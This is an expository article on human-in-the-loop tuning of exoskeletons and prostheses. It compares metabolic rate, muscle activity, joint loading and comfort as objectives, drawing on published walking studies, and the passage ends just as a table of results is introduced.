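# Choosing which measurable bodily cost an assistive machine should minimize

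## What assistive machines optimize and how bodily costs are measured

A hip exoskeleton is a powered frame, worn around the waist and thighs, that adds torque (a turning force) at the hip joint while a person walks. Its motors can deliver that torque early or late in each stride, and a timing that suits one person may suit another badly, so somebody has to set it for each wearer. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this with an exosuit, a soft version in which a cable pulls the thigh backwards from a waist belt. They fixed the peak force at 30 percent of body weight and started the pull when the thigh was furthest forward. For each of eight men, they then searched for the peak and end times at which he used the least energy. The best timings were scattered over about half of the range the team allowed.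 Three of the men did best with the latest peak and the latest end, and the team calculated that one man's best timing would probably not be the best for another.

The same problem comes up with other machines. Exoskeletons can act on the hip, knee or ankle, or on several joints together. A powered prosthesis replaces all or part of a missing limb, and a rehabilitation robot helps a patient practise a movement impaired by an illness such as a stroke. Each has tunable settings, which are numbers in its control software that change what it does to the body, such as the stiffness of an artificial knee or the timing and size of the torque over one stride (the torque profile). In *Body-In-The-Loop*, Felt, Selinger and colleagues (2015) mention a commercial ankle prosthesis with 11 settings and a research leg that at one stage had 42. They estimate that trying five values of a single setting takes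 about half an hour, and trying every combination of two settings takes two and a half hours. With five values of each, 11 settings would have nearly 49 million combinations.

### The optimization loop

Human-in-the-loop optimization avoids the exhaustive search. An algorithm changes the device's settings while a person uses it, measures the response, and chooses the next settings based on it. The designers first pick the objective, the quantity that the algorithm tries to minimize or maximize. Ding and colleagues chose metabolic rate, the energy the body uses per unit of time.

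The men had all walked in the suit at least twice before, so that they would already be used to it. In each trial, a man walked on a treadmill for two minutes while the suit applied one pair of timings and a computer estimated his metabolic rate from his breath. His first six trials used timings spread over the allowed range to give the algorithm initial data, and the algorithm then chose the timings for 14 more. The search took 40 minutes of walking, although the estimates had settled after 21 minutes on average.

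The last step was a separate five-minute walk with the winning timings. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) explain why this step matters in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*. Every reading contains noise, so the lowest of twenty readings is low partly by luck, and reporting it as the result overstates the benefit. In the separate walk, the suit cut energy use by an average of 17.4 percent compared with walking without it, with individual reductions ranging from 6.7 to 33.9 percent. These figures cover seven of the eight men because the team excluded one who reported fatigue.

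Two algorithms are most often used to choose the settings. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by measured cost, shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the better ones, and draws again. Because it relies mainly on the ranking of recent trials, it tolerates noisy measurements and a walker who is still adapting. Slade and colleagues report that researchers have used it on as many as 22 settings at once. Bayesian optimization keeps every measurement and fits a statistical map to them, usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untried setting a predicted cost and a margin of uncertainty. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best so far, counting zero wherever it would not. A setting can score well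 because its predicted cost is low or because the prediction is uncertain. The method needs few trials, but measurements taken before the wearer has adapted continue to affect the map unless the designers remove or discount them. Slade and colleagues see no clear rule for which algorithm will do better on a new problem.

The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists these two as the common algorithms. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) tuned three settings of a hip exoskeleton by testing 24 combinations for three minutes each. With the checks afterwards, a session still took three to four hours per person, most of it spent measuring.

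### Metabolic rate

Nobody can read the body's energy use directly, so researchers calculate it from breath. A gas analyser measures how much oxygen the wearer takes in and how much carbon dioxide comes out, and a standard formula converts the two into power. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, use this version:

P = (0.278 × oxygen + 0.075 × carbon dioxide) ÷ body mass

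Here both gases are in millilitres per minute, mass is in kilograms, and P is in watts per kilogram. A 72 kg walker who takes in 1,000 ml of oxygen a minute and breathes out 850 ml of carbon dioxide is using about 4.7 W/kg. Laboratories use slightly different coefficients. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) uses values that would give a figure about 2 percent higher for the same gas measurements. This difference largely cancels in comparisons within a single study. Subtracting the rate for standing still gives the net metabolic rate.

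The trouble with breath is that it is slow. A walker takes perhaps 20 breaths a minute, so there is one reading every three seconds. Breaths also vary in size, and Felt and colleagues put the signal at only about four times the noise. Worse, the gas at the mouth lags behind the muscles. When the effort changes, the reading drifts towards its new level along a curve that a simple first-order model describes well:

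new reading = (1 − h/τ) × previous reading + (h/τ) × true cost

In this equation, h is the time since the last breath and τ, the time constant, averages 42 seconds. After 42 seconds the reading has covered about 63 percent of the distance to its new level, and after two minutes about 94 percent. Traditionally, researchers wait three minutes for the curve to flatten and then average the readings over the next three minutes, so each setting takes six minutes.

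Because the shape of the curve is known in advance, a computer can fit it to the first two minutes of breaths and estimate where it will level off. This let Ding and colleagues change settings every two minutes, and Janwani and colleagues every three. The estimate can be off because the time constant varies between people, with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, while Ding and colleagues used 42 seconds for everyone. In a slow responder with a time constant of 54 seconds, the reading has moved only 89 percent of the way to its final value after two minutes. Ding and colleagues cite an average error of 4 percent for estimates of this kind, from earlier work on an ankle exoskeleton. Two settings whose energy use differs by less than that are hard to tell apart from a single trial of each.

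### Muscle activity, joint moment and joint contact force

Muscle activity is much quicker to record. In electromyography (EMG), electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical signal of a working muscle. McDonald and colleagues recorded seven muscles of the right leg, 2,000 times a second, in people who had to choose between walking in a crouch and walking uphill. The raw signal swings above and below zero. The researchers filtered out frequencies caused by electrode movement and electronic noise, made the negative values positive, smoothed the result, and averaged it over each stride. They then divided by the same muscle's value in level walking, since the raw voltage depends on where the electrode sits and on the skin beneath it. A value of 1.5 means that the muscle is 50% more active than in level walking.

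Each average needed only five strides, which took seconds. But the signal is easily corrupted. The team discarded a participant's muscle data if even one muscle's signal had persistent interference, which happened with two of the ten participants. Someone also has to choose how to combine the muscles' activity into one number. If two muscles work at levels 1 and 3, their plain average is 2 and the average of their squares is 5. If both work at level 2, the plain average is still 2, but the average of the squares falls to 4. Minimizing the average of the squares therefore favors spreading the work between muscles, while minimizing the plain average does not.

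The joint moment is the net turning effect at a joint. To calculate it, researchers film reflective markers on the body, measure the force under each foot with an instrumented treadmill, and use the laws of motion to work back to the moment that must have produced the movement. When the wearer has an exoskeleton on, this moment includes the exoskeleton's torque, so An and colleagues subtracted the recorded torque to find what the wearer's body supplied. Multiplying the wearer's moment by the speed of the joint gives power, and adding up the power over the parts of the stride where it is positive gives the work the wearer puts into driving the joint. An and colleagues averaged 100 strides from the last two minutes of each six-minute walk.

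Cameras and force plates are confined to the laboratory, but a device can estimate the hip moment as its wearer moves. The exoskeleton of An and colleagues has a motion sensor on each thigh, and a neural network converts the sensor signals into a hip moment. The typical error was 0.07 newton-metres per kilogram on level ground and 0.12 uphill. For their average participant, the level-ground error was about 5 newton-metres, while the device can apply at most 18. They trained a separate network for each kind of slope, so these figures apply when the device is using the right network for the ground it is on.

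A joint moment is a net figure, so the same moment can occur whether the bones press together lightly or hard. Suppose the muscles at the front and back of a knee each pull 5 cm from its centre, and the walker needs a net moment of 50 newton-metres. The front muscles can supply all of it by pulling with 1,000 newtons. Or they can supply 70 newton-metres while the back muscles resist with 20, as happens when people stiffen a leg. The net moment is still 50 newton-metres, but the muscles now pull with a total of 1,800 newtons, nearly all of which presses the bones together.

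This squeezing and the load of the body together make up the joint contact force. To estimate it, researchers need a computer model that divides the net moment among the muscles, and the estimate depends on how the model divides it. Slade and colleagues include joint contact force among the objectives a designer might choose, but they also class joint loading, along with injury risk, fatigue and pain, as difficult to measure directly. Of the four costs described here, joint contact force is the least ready to be the target of a two-minute trial.

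### What a saving is compared with

Researchers report savings against one of two baselines. Some compare assisted walking with walking without the device. Others compare it with the zero-torque condition, in which the person wears the device but gets no assistance. The same machine shows larger savings against the second baseline because wearing the device itself takes energy. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), assistance cut metabolic rate in three tasks by 8.6, 9.3 and 13.0 percent against no exoskeleton, and by 14.5, 14.6 and 15.4 percent against the exoskeleton switched off. Dividing the fractions that remained in the first task, 0.914 by 0.855, shows that wearing the exoskeleton switched off raised metabolic rate by about 7 percent. The same calculation gives 6 and 3 percent for the other tasks.

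Comparison with the zero-torque condition isolates the effect of the torque, which an engineer needs to compare two controllers. A person deciding whether to wear the device needs the comparison with ordinary walking.

Mixing the two baselines can mislead in either direction. Ding and colleagues described their saving as more than 60 percent better than that of earlier devices that assisted only the backward swing of the thigh. They measured their saving against walking in ordinary trousers, but the 10.3 percent they quote for an earlier device came from a comparison with that device unpowered. On a common baseline, their lead would probably have been larger. However, their motors stood beside the treadmill and the wearer carried less than a kilogram, which no self-contained device with motors and a battery could match.

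Subtracting the standing metabolic rate also makes the percentage reduction larger. The net metabolic rate of the men in the exosuit fell from 2.75 to 2.27 W/kg, a 17 percent reduction. If standing uses 1.3 W/kg (a round figure, for illustration), the same saving is 12 percent of their total metabolic rate.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an algorithm optimizes in place of the outcome that matters. When metabolic rate is the proxy, gas measured at the mouth stands in for energy use, which in turn stands in for how much the machine helps. The first substitution rests on the chemistry of respiration, but the second is a judgement about what counts as help. Slade and colleagues advise designers to avoid such proxies unless they have first checked them against the real outcome.

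The choice of measure would matter little if every measure favoured the same setting. An and colleagues tested this with a hip exoskeleton that reproduces the wearer's own hip moment at a fifth of its size after a delay, which they varied from 40 to 320 milliseconds. On level ground, the wearer's hip did least work at the shortest delay, energy use was lowest at 180 milliseconds, and ratings of comfort and benefit were highest at 250. Across the level and sloping walks together, delay had a clear effect on hip work but no statistically detectable effect on energy use or the ratings, so the results do not establish three separate optima. With eight participants, however, the study could easily have missed a real preference. The safer conclusion is that a designer who wants to reduce the hip's work has a reason to keep the delay short, and would not have found that reason in the energy measurements.

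Wearers also want things that gas analysers, electrodes and force plates don't record. Comfort is the best documented of these because people report it themselves. Pilot participants complained of discomfort when An and colleagues raised the delay above 320 milliseconds. In a study by Janwani and colleagues, one of the three people tested was most comfortable with the exoskeleton turned off but used the least energy with one of its torques near the maximum. That person was new to the device, and the only experienced wearer found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient, so practice may bring the most comfortable and most efficient settings closer together.

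Steadiness is harder to quantify because researchers have not agreed on a measure of balance that an algorithm could use. Nalam, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *Admittance Control Based Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Hip Exoskeleton Reduces Human Exertion*, point out that tuning torque to minimize metabolic cost can pull a joint away from its natural pattern of movement. Slade and colleagues add speed, pain and appearance to the list, and expect priorities to shift when a person is tired or the ground is risky. Their list is based on researchers' judgement rather than a survey of wearers, and it omits the feeling of being in control of one's own legs.

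Researchers disagree about what assistive machines should optimize. Most studies minimize metabolic rate, which measures the whole body's effort as a single number. Some researchers would instead minimize muscle activity, because a walker can exhaust one muscle while the body as a whole still has energy. Those most concerned about injury would reduce the load on joints and the risk of a fall, even if the wearer burns more energy. Others would optimize for the wearer's preference, often by offering two settings at a time and letting an algorithm learn from the choices. Some would consider several objectives at once, find the settings that give the best available trade-offs, and let a person choose among them. In rehabilitation, some reject minimizing effort because patients who are relearning to walk need to do the work themselves.

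## The case for minimizing energy use

Assisting one joint changes how hard muscles work at other joints. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021) found that assisting only the ankle also made the large buttock muscle, which drives the hip, less active. When they applied force to bend the knee, a thigh muscle that straightens it sometimes became more active. An electrode on the calf would record neither change. The wearer's oxygen consumption combines both in one measurement, because every working muscle uses energy. This is the main reason for preferring metabolic rate to anything measured at one joint or muscle.

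Metabolic rate is also objective, in that the wearer does not have to rate anything. If laboratories use the same baseline, it is easier to compare between them than muscle signals or comfort ratings.

Felt and colleagues add that minimizing energy use may partly take comfort into account, because a wearer in pain is likely to resist the machine or walk awkwardly to avoid the pain, and both take energy. This is plausible, but it can't be relied on to keep the wearer comfortable. In most of the tests by Franks and colleagues, the algorithm raised the ankle torque to the limit they had set for comfort. They later lowered that limit from 1 to 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram of body mass, because participants could not walk comfortably with the higher torque once other joints were also being assisted. The more defensible view is therefore that a machine should minimize energy use within limits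 set by comfort, as researchers already do in these experiments.

### People already save energy when they walk

Walking faster uses more energy per minute, but walking very slowly makes the journey longer. The energy used per metre is therefore lowest at some speed in between, and people tend to choose a speed close to it. They also tend to choose the step width and step frequency (the number of steps per minute) that use the least energy. Felt and colleagues had eight people walk in time with a metronome and estimated the step frequency at which each used the least energy. On average, the estimates were within 1 percent of the frequency the person chose without a metronome, although individual estimates were off by several percent.

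A match like this does not prove that people are seeking low energy use. Evolution or a lifetime of practice could have fixed the habit, or people could be pursuing something else, such as stability, that happens to keep energy use low. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tested this by changing which step frequency used the least energy. Nine people wore light exoskeletons that resisted their knee movement by an amount that depended on step frequency. On one day, the resistance rose with step frequency, so that walking took the least energy with slower steps than usual. On another day, the resistance fell with step frequency, so that quicker steps than usual took the least energy.

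For the first 12 minutes, the participants kept to their old frequency of about 108 steps a minute. They then spent 15 minutes trying fast and slow steps, partly in time with a metronome. When they could choose freely again, they moved towards the new optimum at once. They settled at about six fewer steps a minute in one condition and seven more in the other, which cut their net energy use by 8.1 and 4.0 percent, respectively.

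When a metronome held participants at a tempo with little resistance and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a tempo with more resistance but lower total energy use, so they were not simply avoiding the resistance. The researchers accept that no experiment of this kind can exclude every other goal, but a rival explanation would have to predict changes in the same directions and of about the same size. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) concluded that saving energy is also a major objective in how people control their step width.

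The 12 minutes without any change are a problem for the view. *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits* (Selinger, Wong and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with 36 people. Some participants whose steps naturally varied a lot discovered the lower-energy step frequency by themselves, but most kept their old frequency until the researchers had given them experience of steps that used less energy. *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation* (Simha, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that even the steepest energy penalty tested for keeping the old frequency did not prompt people to search for a better one.

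These experiments support energy as an objective because they suggest that the machine and its wearer would both be working to reduce energy use. They also mean that a wearer may walk for a long time in a way that wastes much of the machine's assistance. Whether people can feel an energy saving well enough to choose a device by it is a separate question.

### How much of the saving comes from practice

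Most later optimization experiments follow one that Zhang and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017. They used an ankle exoskeleton whose motors stood beside the treadmill. An algorithm adjusted the size and timing of the peak torque and how long the torque took to rise and fall. Each combination ran for two minutes. Franks and colleagues report that the optimized profiles cut the metabolic energy used in walking by 24 percent compared with zero torque, which was among the largest reductions achieved by then. In *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology* (Kulick, 2017), team member Steven Collins said that earlier exoskeletons had improved walking less than they should have.

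A saving like this combines the effects of using a torque profile that suits most people, adjusting that profile to one person, and the practice that person gets during the tuning. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, separated these effects. They first tested 15 young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton with a generic profile, the average of the best profiles from ten people in a pilot study. The participants then trained with assistance at both ankles for 72 minutes a day on five days, before the tests.

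The participants trained in three groups. One group walked with the generic profile throughout. For the second, an algorithm searched for the profile that minimized the walker's energy use, continuing each day from where it had stopped the day before. For the third, the algorithm started over each day, so these participants kept encountering very different profiles.

On the first day, the generic profile reduced energy use by 10 percent compared with zero torque. By the end, in the group whose optimization had continued from day to day, the generic profile reduced it by 31 percent and customized profiles reduced it by 39 percent. About half of the final reduction therefore came from practice, and about a quarter each from the generic profile and customization. The split is approximate because the 10 percent is an average over all 15 people and the later figures come from one group.

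People who had trained only with the generic profile used 28 percent less energy with it, nearly as large a saving as in the group whose profiles kept changing. In the group whose optimization restarted every day, the generic profile saved 17.5 percent and the newly optimized profiles only about 12 percent. Varying the settings helped when the range narrowed towards good ones, but constantly introducing new settings seems to have kept people from learning to use any of them well.

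To find how long the learning took, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to the energy used with the generic profile:

energy use = a + a₀ × e^(−ωt)

Here t is the number of minutes spent walking with assistance, a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is how far above that level a beginner starts, and ω sets the speed of learning. People counted as expert once the curve was within 5 percent of a. This took 109 minutes across all participants, 131 in the group with continuing optimization and 218 in the group that had only the generic profile. Most exoskeleton studies give people less time than that.

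Other devices may be quicker to learn. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* (2019) followed people who walked with a 20.4 kg load and an exosuit that assisted the hip. Compared with the unpowered suit, the powered suit reduced their energy use by 6.2 percent in the first session and 10.5 percent in the third, after which the reduction stopped growing. Five months later, it was still 10.1 percent.

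Practice also changes which settings are best. In the group with continuing optimization, the timings settled quickly, but the best peak torque was still rising when the experiment ended. The fitted curve suggested it would take about 32 hours of optimization to level off. A profile tuned in one session therefore suits a beginner, and a machine that minimizes energy would need to retune itself as its wearer improves.

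### Which joints to assist

Franks and colleagues compared assistance at the hip, knee and ankle with one machine that could assist all three. Its motors stood beside the treadmill, but the frame weighed 13.5 kg. An algorithm tuned four settings for the ankle, eight for the hip, ten for the knee, or all 22 at once. The four participants were members of the research team, because the experiments took each of them at least 50 hours. Only three took part in the tests that assisted one joint, and three in the tests that assisted two.

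Compared with zero torque, assistance saved 30 percent at the ankle, 26 percent at the hip and 13 percent at the knee, though the knee result was not statistically significant. Assisting the hip and ankle together saved 42 percent, and assisting all three joints saved 50 percent. The single-joint savings add up to 69 percent, so they overlap. This is probably because people change how they walk to get the most out of help at one joint, which also benefits other joints, as seen in the buttock muscle.

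The weight of the frame offset much of the energy saving. Net metabolic rate was 2.86 W/kg in ordinary walking and 3.92 W/kg in the machine with no torque. Halving the higher figure gives 1.96 W/kg, about a third below ordinary walking, so more than half of the reduction only made up for the extra energy needed to walk in the machine. By the same calculation, hip assistance alone would bring the wearer to about 2.90 W/kg, no better than walking without the machine. But a device built only for the hip would be much lighter, and Franks and colleagues suggest that assisting one well-chosen joint may be the more efficient design. Their results show what a few very practised people can achieve in a laboratory, and are weak evidence of how much energy a new user would save.

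### Tuning a device outdoors

Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, tuned an ankle exoskeleton without measuring breath at all. They began with recordings of about 3,600 conditions from an earlier experiment, in which laboratory instruments and cheap sensors on the exoskeleton had run side by side. They used the recordings to train a model that compares two torque profiles. Its inputs are the settings of each profile and the angle and speed of the wearer's ankle while using it. The model takes the differences between the two sets of inputs, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, and adds the results to get a single number, w. It then converts w into the probability that the first profile uses less energy:

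probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w))

If w is 0, each profile has a 50 percent chance of requiring less energy than the other. If w is 1.1, the first has a 75 percent chance. The exoskeleton's computer compares every pair of profiles in a batch, adds up the probabilities for each profile, and ranks them by the total. The optimization algorithm needs only this ranking, so the model doesn't have to estimate how many watts a profile saves.

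In the laboratory, nine people tried eight batches in 32 minutes, a quarter of the time needed with breath measurements. The two methods produced settings within 5 percent of each other and led to similar energy use. The team then built a self-contained exoskeleton weighing 1.2 kg per ankle, with a waist-mounted battery that lasts at least half an hour. Ten people wore it for an hour on a public pavement, walking in short bouts at speeds they chose in response to audio prompts. The model could compare a profile with others after only 44 continuous steps, so fairly short walks supplied usable data.

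A separate outdoor test measured energy use from people's breath. With the tuned exoskeleton, people used 17 percent less energy per metre than in normal shoes and walked 9 percent faster. The team compare the saving to taking off a 9.2 kg backpack. On a treadmill, the saving was 16 percent at 1.25 metres per second and 23 percent at 1.5.

The tuned profiles gave roughly twice the benefit of a generic one, which makes customization look more important than it did in the experiment by Poggensee and Collins. But the generic profile came from treadmill tests, and people outdoors did best with larger torques, so a generic profile developed outdoors might have narrowed the difference. The model also ranks profiles higher when they combine late, strong torque with a well-extended ankle at push-off, because these accompanied low energy use in the recordings. Somebody whose ankle moves differently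 after a stroke may save energy in another way, and the model could rank the profiles wrongly for them.

### Older adults and a commercial device

Most of these savings were measured in young, healthy people. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024) tuned ankle assistance for older adults, with walking speed as a second objective. Energy use was 19.2 percent lower than when wearing the device with zero torque. It was also 12.7 percent lower than in normal shoes, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it is not yet clear that older people use less energy with the device than without it.

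*The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load* (Sefton, Neal and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of the Dephy ExoBoot, a commercial powered ankle exoskeleton, in a military task. Nine people walked uphill on a treadmill in a warm room, carrying 30 percent of their body weight. Each walked once with the exoskeleton and once without it, a week apart and in random order. The slope increased in stages, and people walked until they were exhausted or reached 40 minutes.

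Walkers used 9.74 kilocalories a minute with the exoskeleton and 10.80 without it, a saving of 9.8 percent. The steepest walking came last, so stopping early would by itself lower a person's average. When the team trimmed each person's two walks to the same length, the saving was still 9.1 percent.

The exoskeleton lowered energy use but did not make walks longer on average. In the individual records, walks averaged 25.4 minutes without it and 24.0 minutes with it. Five people lasted longer with it, three stopped sooner, and one completed both walks. The man with the largest fall in energy use, from 10.7 to 8.3 kilocalories a minute, had foot pain and stopped after 22 minutes, although he had managed all 40 without the device. He said the device "didn't do anything". A woman whose exoskeleton was too big tripped often and lasted 12 minutes instead of 21, although her energy use fell by 13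 percent. The boots came in only a few sizes, and a better fit might have prevented both failures. But anyone judging the device by energy use alone would have counted both as successes.

The table lists the main results with their baselines. Compared with ordinary walking, the largest reduction in energy use in these experiments was 33 percent with motors beside the treadmill and 23 percent with a device that the wearer carried.

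| Experiment | Device and walkers | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ankle, external motors | 24% | Zero torque |
| Poggensee and Collins | Both ankles, external motors, trained young adults | 39% | Zero torque |
| Franks and colleagues | Whole leg, external motors, four researchers | 50% | Zero torque |
| Same experiment | Same device and walkers | 33% | No exoskeleton |
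| Slade and colleagues | Self-contained ankle device, treadmill at 1.5 metres per second | 23% | Normal shoes |
| Same experiment | Same device, outdoors, energy per distance | 17% | Normal shoes |
| Lakmazaheri and colleagues | Ankle device, older adults | 12.7% (not significant) | Normal shoes |
| Sefton and colleagues | Commercial ankle device, uphill with a load | 9.8% | No exoskeleton |

### Whether the measurement takes too long

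Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton* that optimization can require hours of continuous walking, which disabled people may not be able to endure. An optimization method that exhausts them would be a poor one, even if its objective is good.

Better use of the breath data removes part of the difficulty. Felt and colleagues changed the setting slowly and continuously from one end of its range to the other, instead of holding each setting until the readings leveled off. Because they knew how far breath lags behind effort, they could work out which curve of energy use best reproduced the readings and find the setting at its lowest point. This cut the walking time from over an hour to less than ten minutes, with similar accuracy. They demonstrated it only for step frequency, in healthy people without an assistive device.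 A single sweep is not enough for several settings, so they proposed a step-by-step search for those cases.

Other methods, such as the motion-based model of Slade and colleagues, do not need the mask. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous multi-joint soft exosuit*, instead chose the settings that delivered the most mechanical power to the ankle, which sensors on the suit can measure. They tried 16 settings for 45 strides each, which took roughly 12 minutes of walking. When seven people then walked with a loaded rucksack, the tuned suit reduced their energy use by 14.9 percent compared with wearing no suit and by 22 percent compared with wearing the suit unpowered.

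Device power is a less dependable guide over longer periods. As the people trained by Poggensee and Collins became more skilled, they took less power from the exoskeleton while saving more energy. But the customized profiles delivered more mechanical work than the generic one, so power may still help rank settings for one person on one day. It would be a poor measure of how well that person was learning to use the device.

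None of these methods shortens the practice itself, and people with neurological conditions often learn new movements more slowly. But a device that can tune itself from its own sensors could let a patient practice outside the laboratory, spreading the two hours or more over many short walks and stopping whenever they were tired. This is the best reply to the objection, although researchers still have to show that the sensor-based estimates are accurate for people with impaired walking.

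Muscle signals offer another quick estimate of energy use. Xu and colleagues used them to cut the time spent measuring each setting from about 120 seconds to 25. *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters* (2024) combines muscle signals into a score that closely follows energy use. When an algorithm minimized the score by changing people's step frequency, their energy use fell too. In that method, the designer still aims to reduce energy use but estimates it with electrodes instead of a breathing mask.

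## The case for minimizing muscle activity

Muscle signals can stand in for energy use when a breathing mask is impractical, but some researchers would minimize muscle activity for its own sake. Their main argument is that muscles tire individually. Somebody painting a ceiling has to stop when their shoulders are too tired to continue, even if their body as a whole is using little energy.

Muscle activity and whole-body energy use can change in opposite directions. *Task-Dependent Effectiveness of a Quasi-Direct-Drive Upper-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), a pilot study, tested a powered arm exoskeleton on seven men doing overhead work. During static holding, the device reduced the activity of the upper trapezius, a muscle between the neck and the shoulder, by 68 percent, but whole-body energy use rose by 57 percent. Energy use also rose by 31 percent when the men were moving objects, an increase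 the study reports as statistically significant. A designer who looked only at energy use would have abandoned the device, even though it might help a worker whose shoulders tire first.

Muscle activity can also be measured in seconds, whereas breath measurements take minutes. Muscle forces cause much of the load on joints, so a device that reduces muscle activity may also protect the joints.

### Effort and fatigue

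To combine several muscles into one number, McDonald and colleagues use a general formula, a weighted mean of the activations after raising each to a power p:

cost = (w₁A₁^p + w₂A₂^p + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the activation of the first muscle, w₁ is the weight given to that activation, and so on for the other muscles. In simulations, activation is the fraction of a muscle's fibres that are working, from 0 to 1. In experiments, it is the muscle's electrical signal relative to a reference value, so it can exceed 1.

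Suppose two muscles can share a task either by both working at an activity of 0.5 or by one working at 0.8 and the other at 0.1. With equal weights and a power of p = 1, the uneven pattern has the lower cost, at 0.45 compared with 0.50. With p = 2, the even pattern has the lower cost, at 0.25 compared with 0.325, because a higher power makes the busiest muscle count for more. As p grows without limit, only the busiest muscle matters, and the comparison is between 0.5 and 0.8.

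The weights can reverse the result. If the muscle working at 0.1 is three times as large as the other, and the weights follow muscle volume, the uneven pattern scores lower at p = 2 as well, with 0.17 against 0.25 for the even pattern. Volume weights with p = 1 give a measure of effort, which should roughly follow energy use because large muscles use more energy at a given activation. Equal weights with p = 2 or more give a measure of fatigue, because exhausting a small muscle then counts as much as exhausting a large one.

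*A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* (2025) found that muscle activations raised to a power are the most common way to represent effort in simulated movement, appearing in 43 percent of papers. The review also describes a comparison of simulated walking by Ackermann and van den Bogert. Minimizing effort rather than fatigue kept the knee straighter early in each step and made the foot hit the ground harder.

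### Crouching or climbing

In ordinary level walking, energy use and muscle activity tend to rise and fall together. McDonald and colleagues looked for two ways of walking that would separate them. Walking on the level in a crouch uses a moderate amount of energy but heavily loads the muscles that straighten the knee. Walking upright on a slope can use more energy but spreads the work more evenly across muscles.

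Ten healthy adults took part. While they crouched, a screen showed their silhouette beneath a virtual ceiling set at 93 percent of their height, and they had to stay under it without hunching. They always walked at their preferred crouching speed, which averaged 1.15 metres per second. Each person compared the crouch with five gradients from 0 to 24 percent, one at a time and in random order. After trying both for three minutes, they chose one and continued it for five more.

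All ten participants preferred upright walking at gradients up to 12 percent. Seven still preferred it at 18 percent, and none did at 24 percent.

The most informative comparison is between the crouch and the steepest slope each person chose over it. For seven of the eight people with usable muscle data, the chosen slope used more energy than the crouch but had a lower mean squared activation (p = 2 with equal weights). On average, crouching used 19 percent less energy than the chosen slope, but mean squared activation was 66 percent higher and activation of the most active muscle was 44 percent higher. The eighth person used almost the same energy either way.

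On the slopes that people rejected, muscle activity was no longer detectably lower than in the crouch, and crouching used about a third less energy. This suggests that people save energy when they can without overloading a muscle.

The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes give up an energy saving, but it is less clear why the participants did so. The effort measure, with volume weights and p = 1, was also 23 percent higher in the crouch. The participants may therefore have been trying to save energy but misjudged their energy use from how hard their muscles were working. They could also have found crouching uncomfortable or watching the screen tiresome. Nobody measured whether any muscle became fatigued.

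The misjudgement explanation leads to much the same design advice. If people judge how much effort walking takes by their hardest-working muscles, they may dislike a device that saves energy by overloading one of them. That is an inference, since none of the participants wore a device.

### What simulated walkers minimize

Computer models offer another way to test what people minimize. *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* (Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 92 muscles in the legs and trunk. A computer searched, without copying recorded movements, for the muscle activity that would move the model forward at a set speed with the lowest bodily cost. If the resulting movement looks like human walking, people may minimize a similar cost.

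The formula that worked best added the squares of metabolic rate, muscle activation and joint acceleration, along with some smaller terms. The simulated walk resembled recordings of a real adult and used 3.55 joules per kilogram per metre, within the range other researchers have measured. With the same formula, the model started running at 2.23 metres per second, slightly above the speeds at which people do. When the team weakened the model's hip or calf muscles, it walked much as patients with those weaknesses do.

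Without the activation term, several muscles worked unrealistically hard. The model also needed the energy term, because minimizing squared activation alone made the trunk sway too much and the feet land too far apart. Some earlier two-dimensional simulations had done better with activation than with energy, but their models couldn't sway sideways, so they could not have shown this fault. The simulations therefore suggest that muscle activation is only part of what people minimize.

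Even that conclusion depends on the model being right. Falisse and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand until the walk looked human. Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, kept the weights of a similar model fixed and compared it with nine sets of experiments, including McDonald and colleagues' experiments on crouching and climbing. The model predicted well how stride frequency changes with walking speed, but it underestimated the extra energy needed to walk on slopes by 27 percent. One reason is that its simulated muscles were too efficient, converting up to 58 percent of their energy into work, whereas the figure measured in laboratory experiments is 20 to 30 percent. The researchers also could not rule out faults in the cost formula. So a realistic walk is only modest evidence that people minimize a particular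 formula.

### Tuning devices with muscle signals

Xu and colleagues based their optimization on a single muscle, the rectus femoris at the front of the thigh, which helps swing the leg forward. They needed only 25 seconds of muscle signal for each setting. They chose this muscle partly because an electrode there does not get in the way of the exoskeleton, a 3.5 kg device worn at the hip. The algorithm tuned the size and timing of the peak torque, and how long the torque took to rise and to fall.

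Four people completed the optimization twice, once with CMA-ES and once with Bayesian optimization. They later walked with the exoskeleton using the tuned settings, with it giving no assistance, and without it. The table shows the change in rectus femoris activity relative to walking without the exoskeleton.

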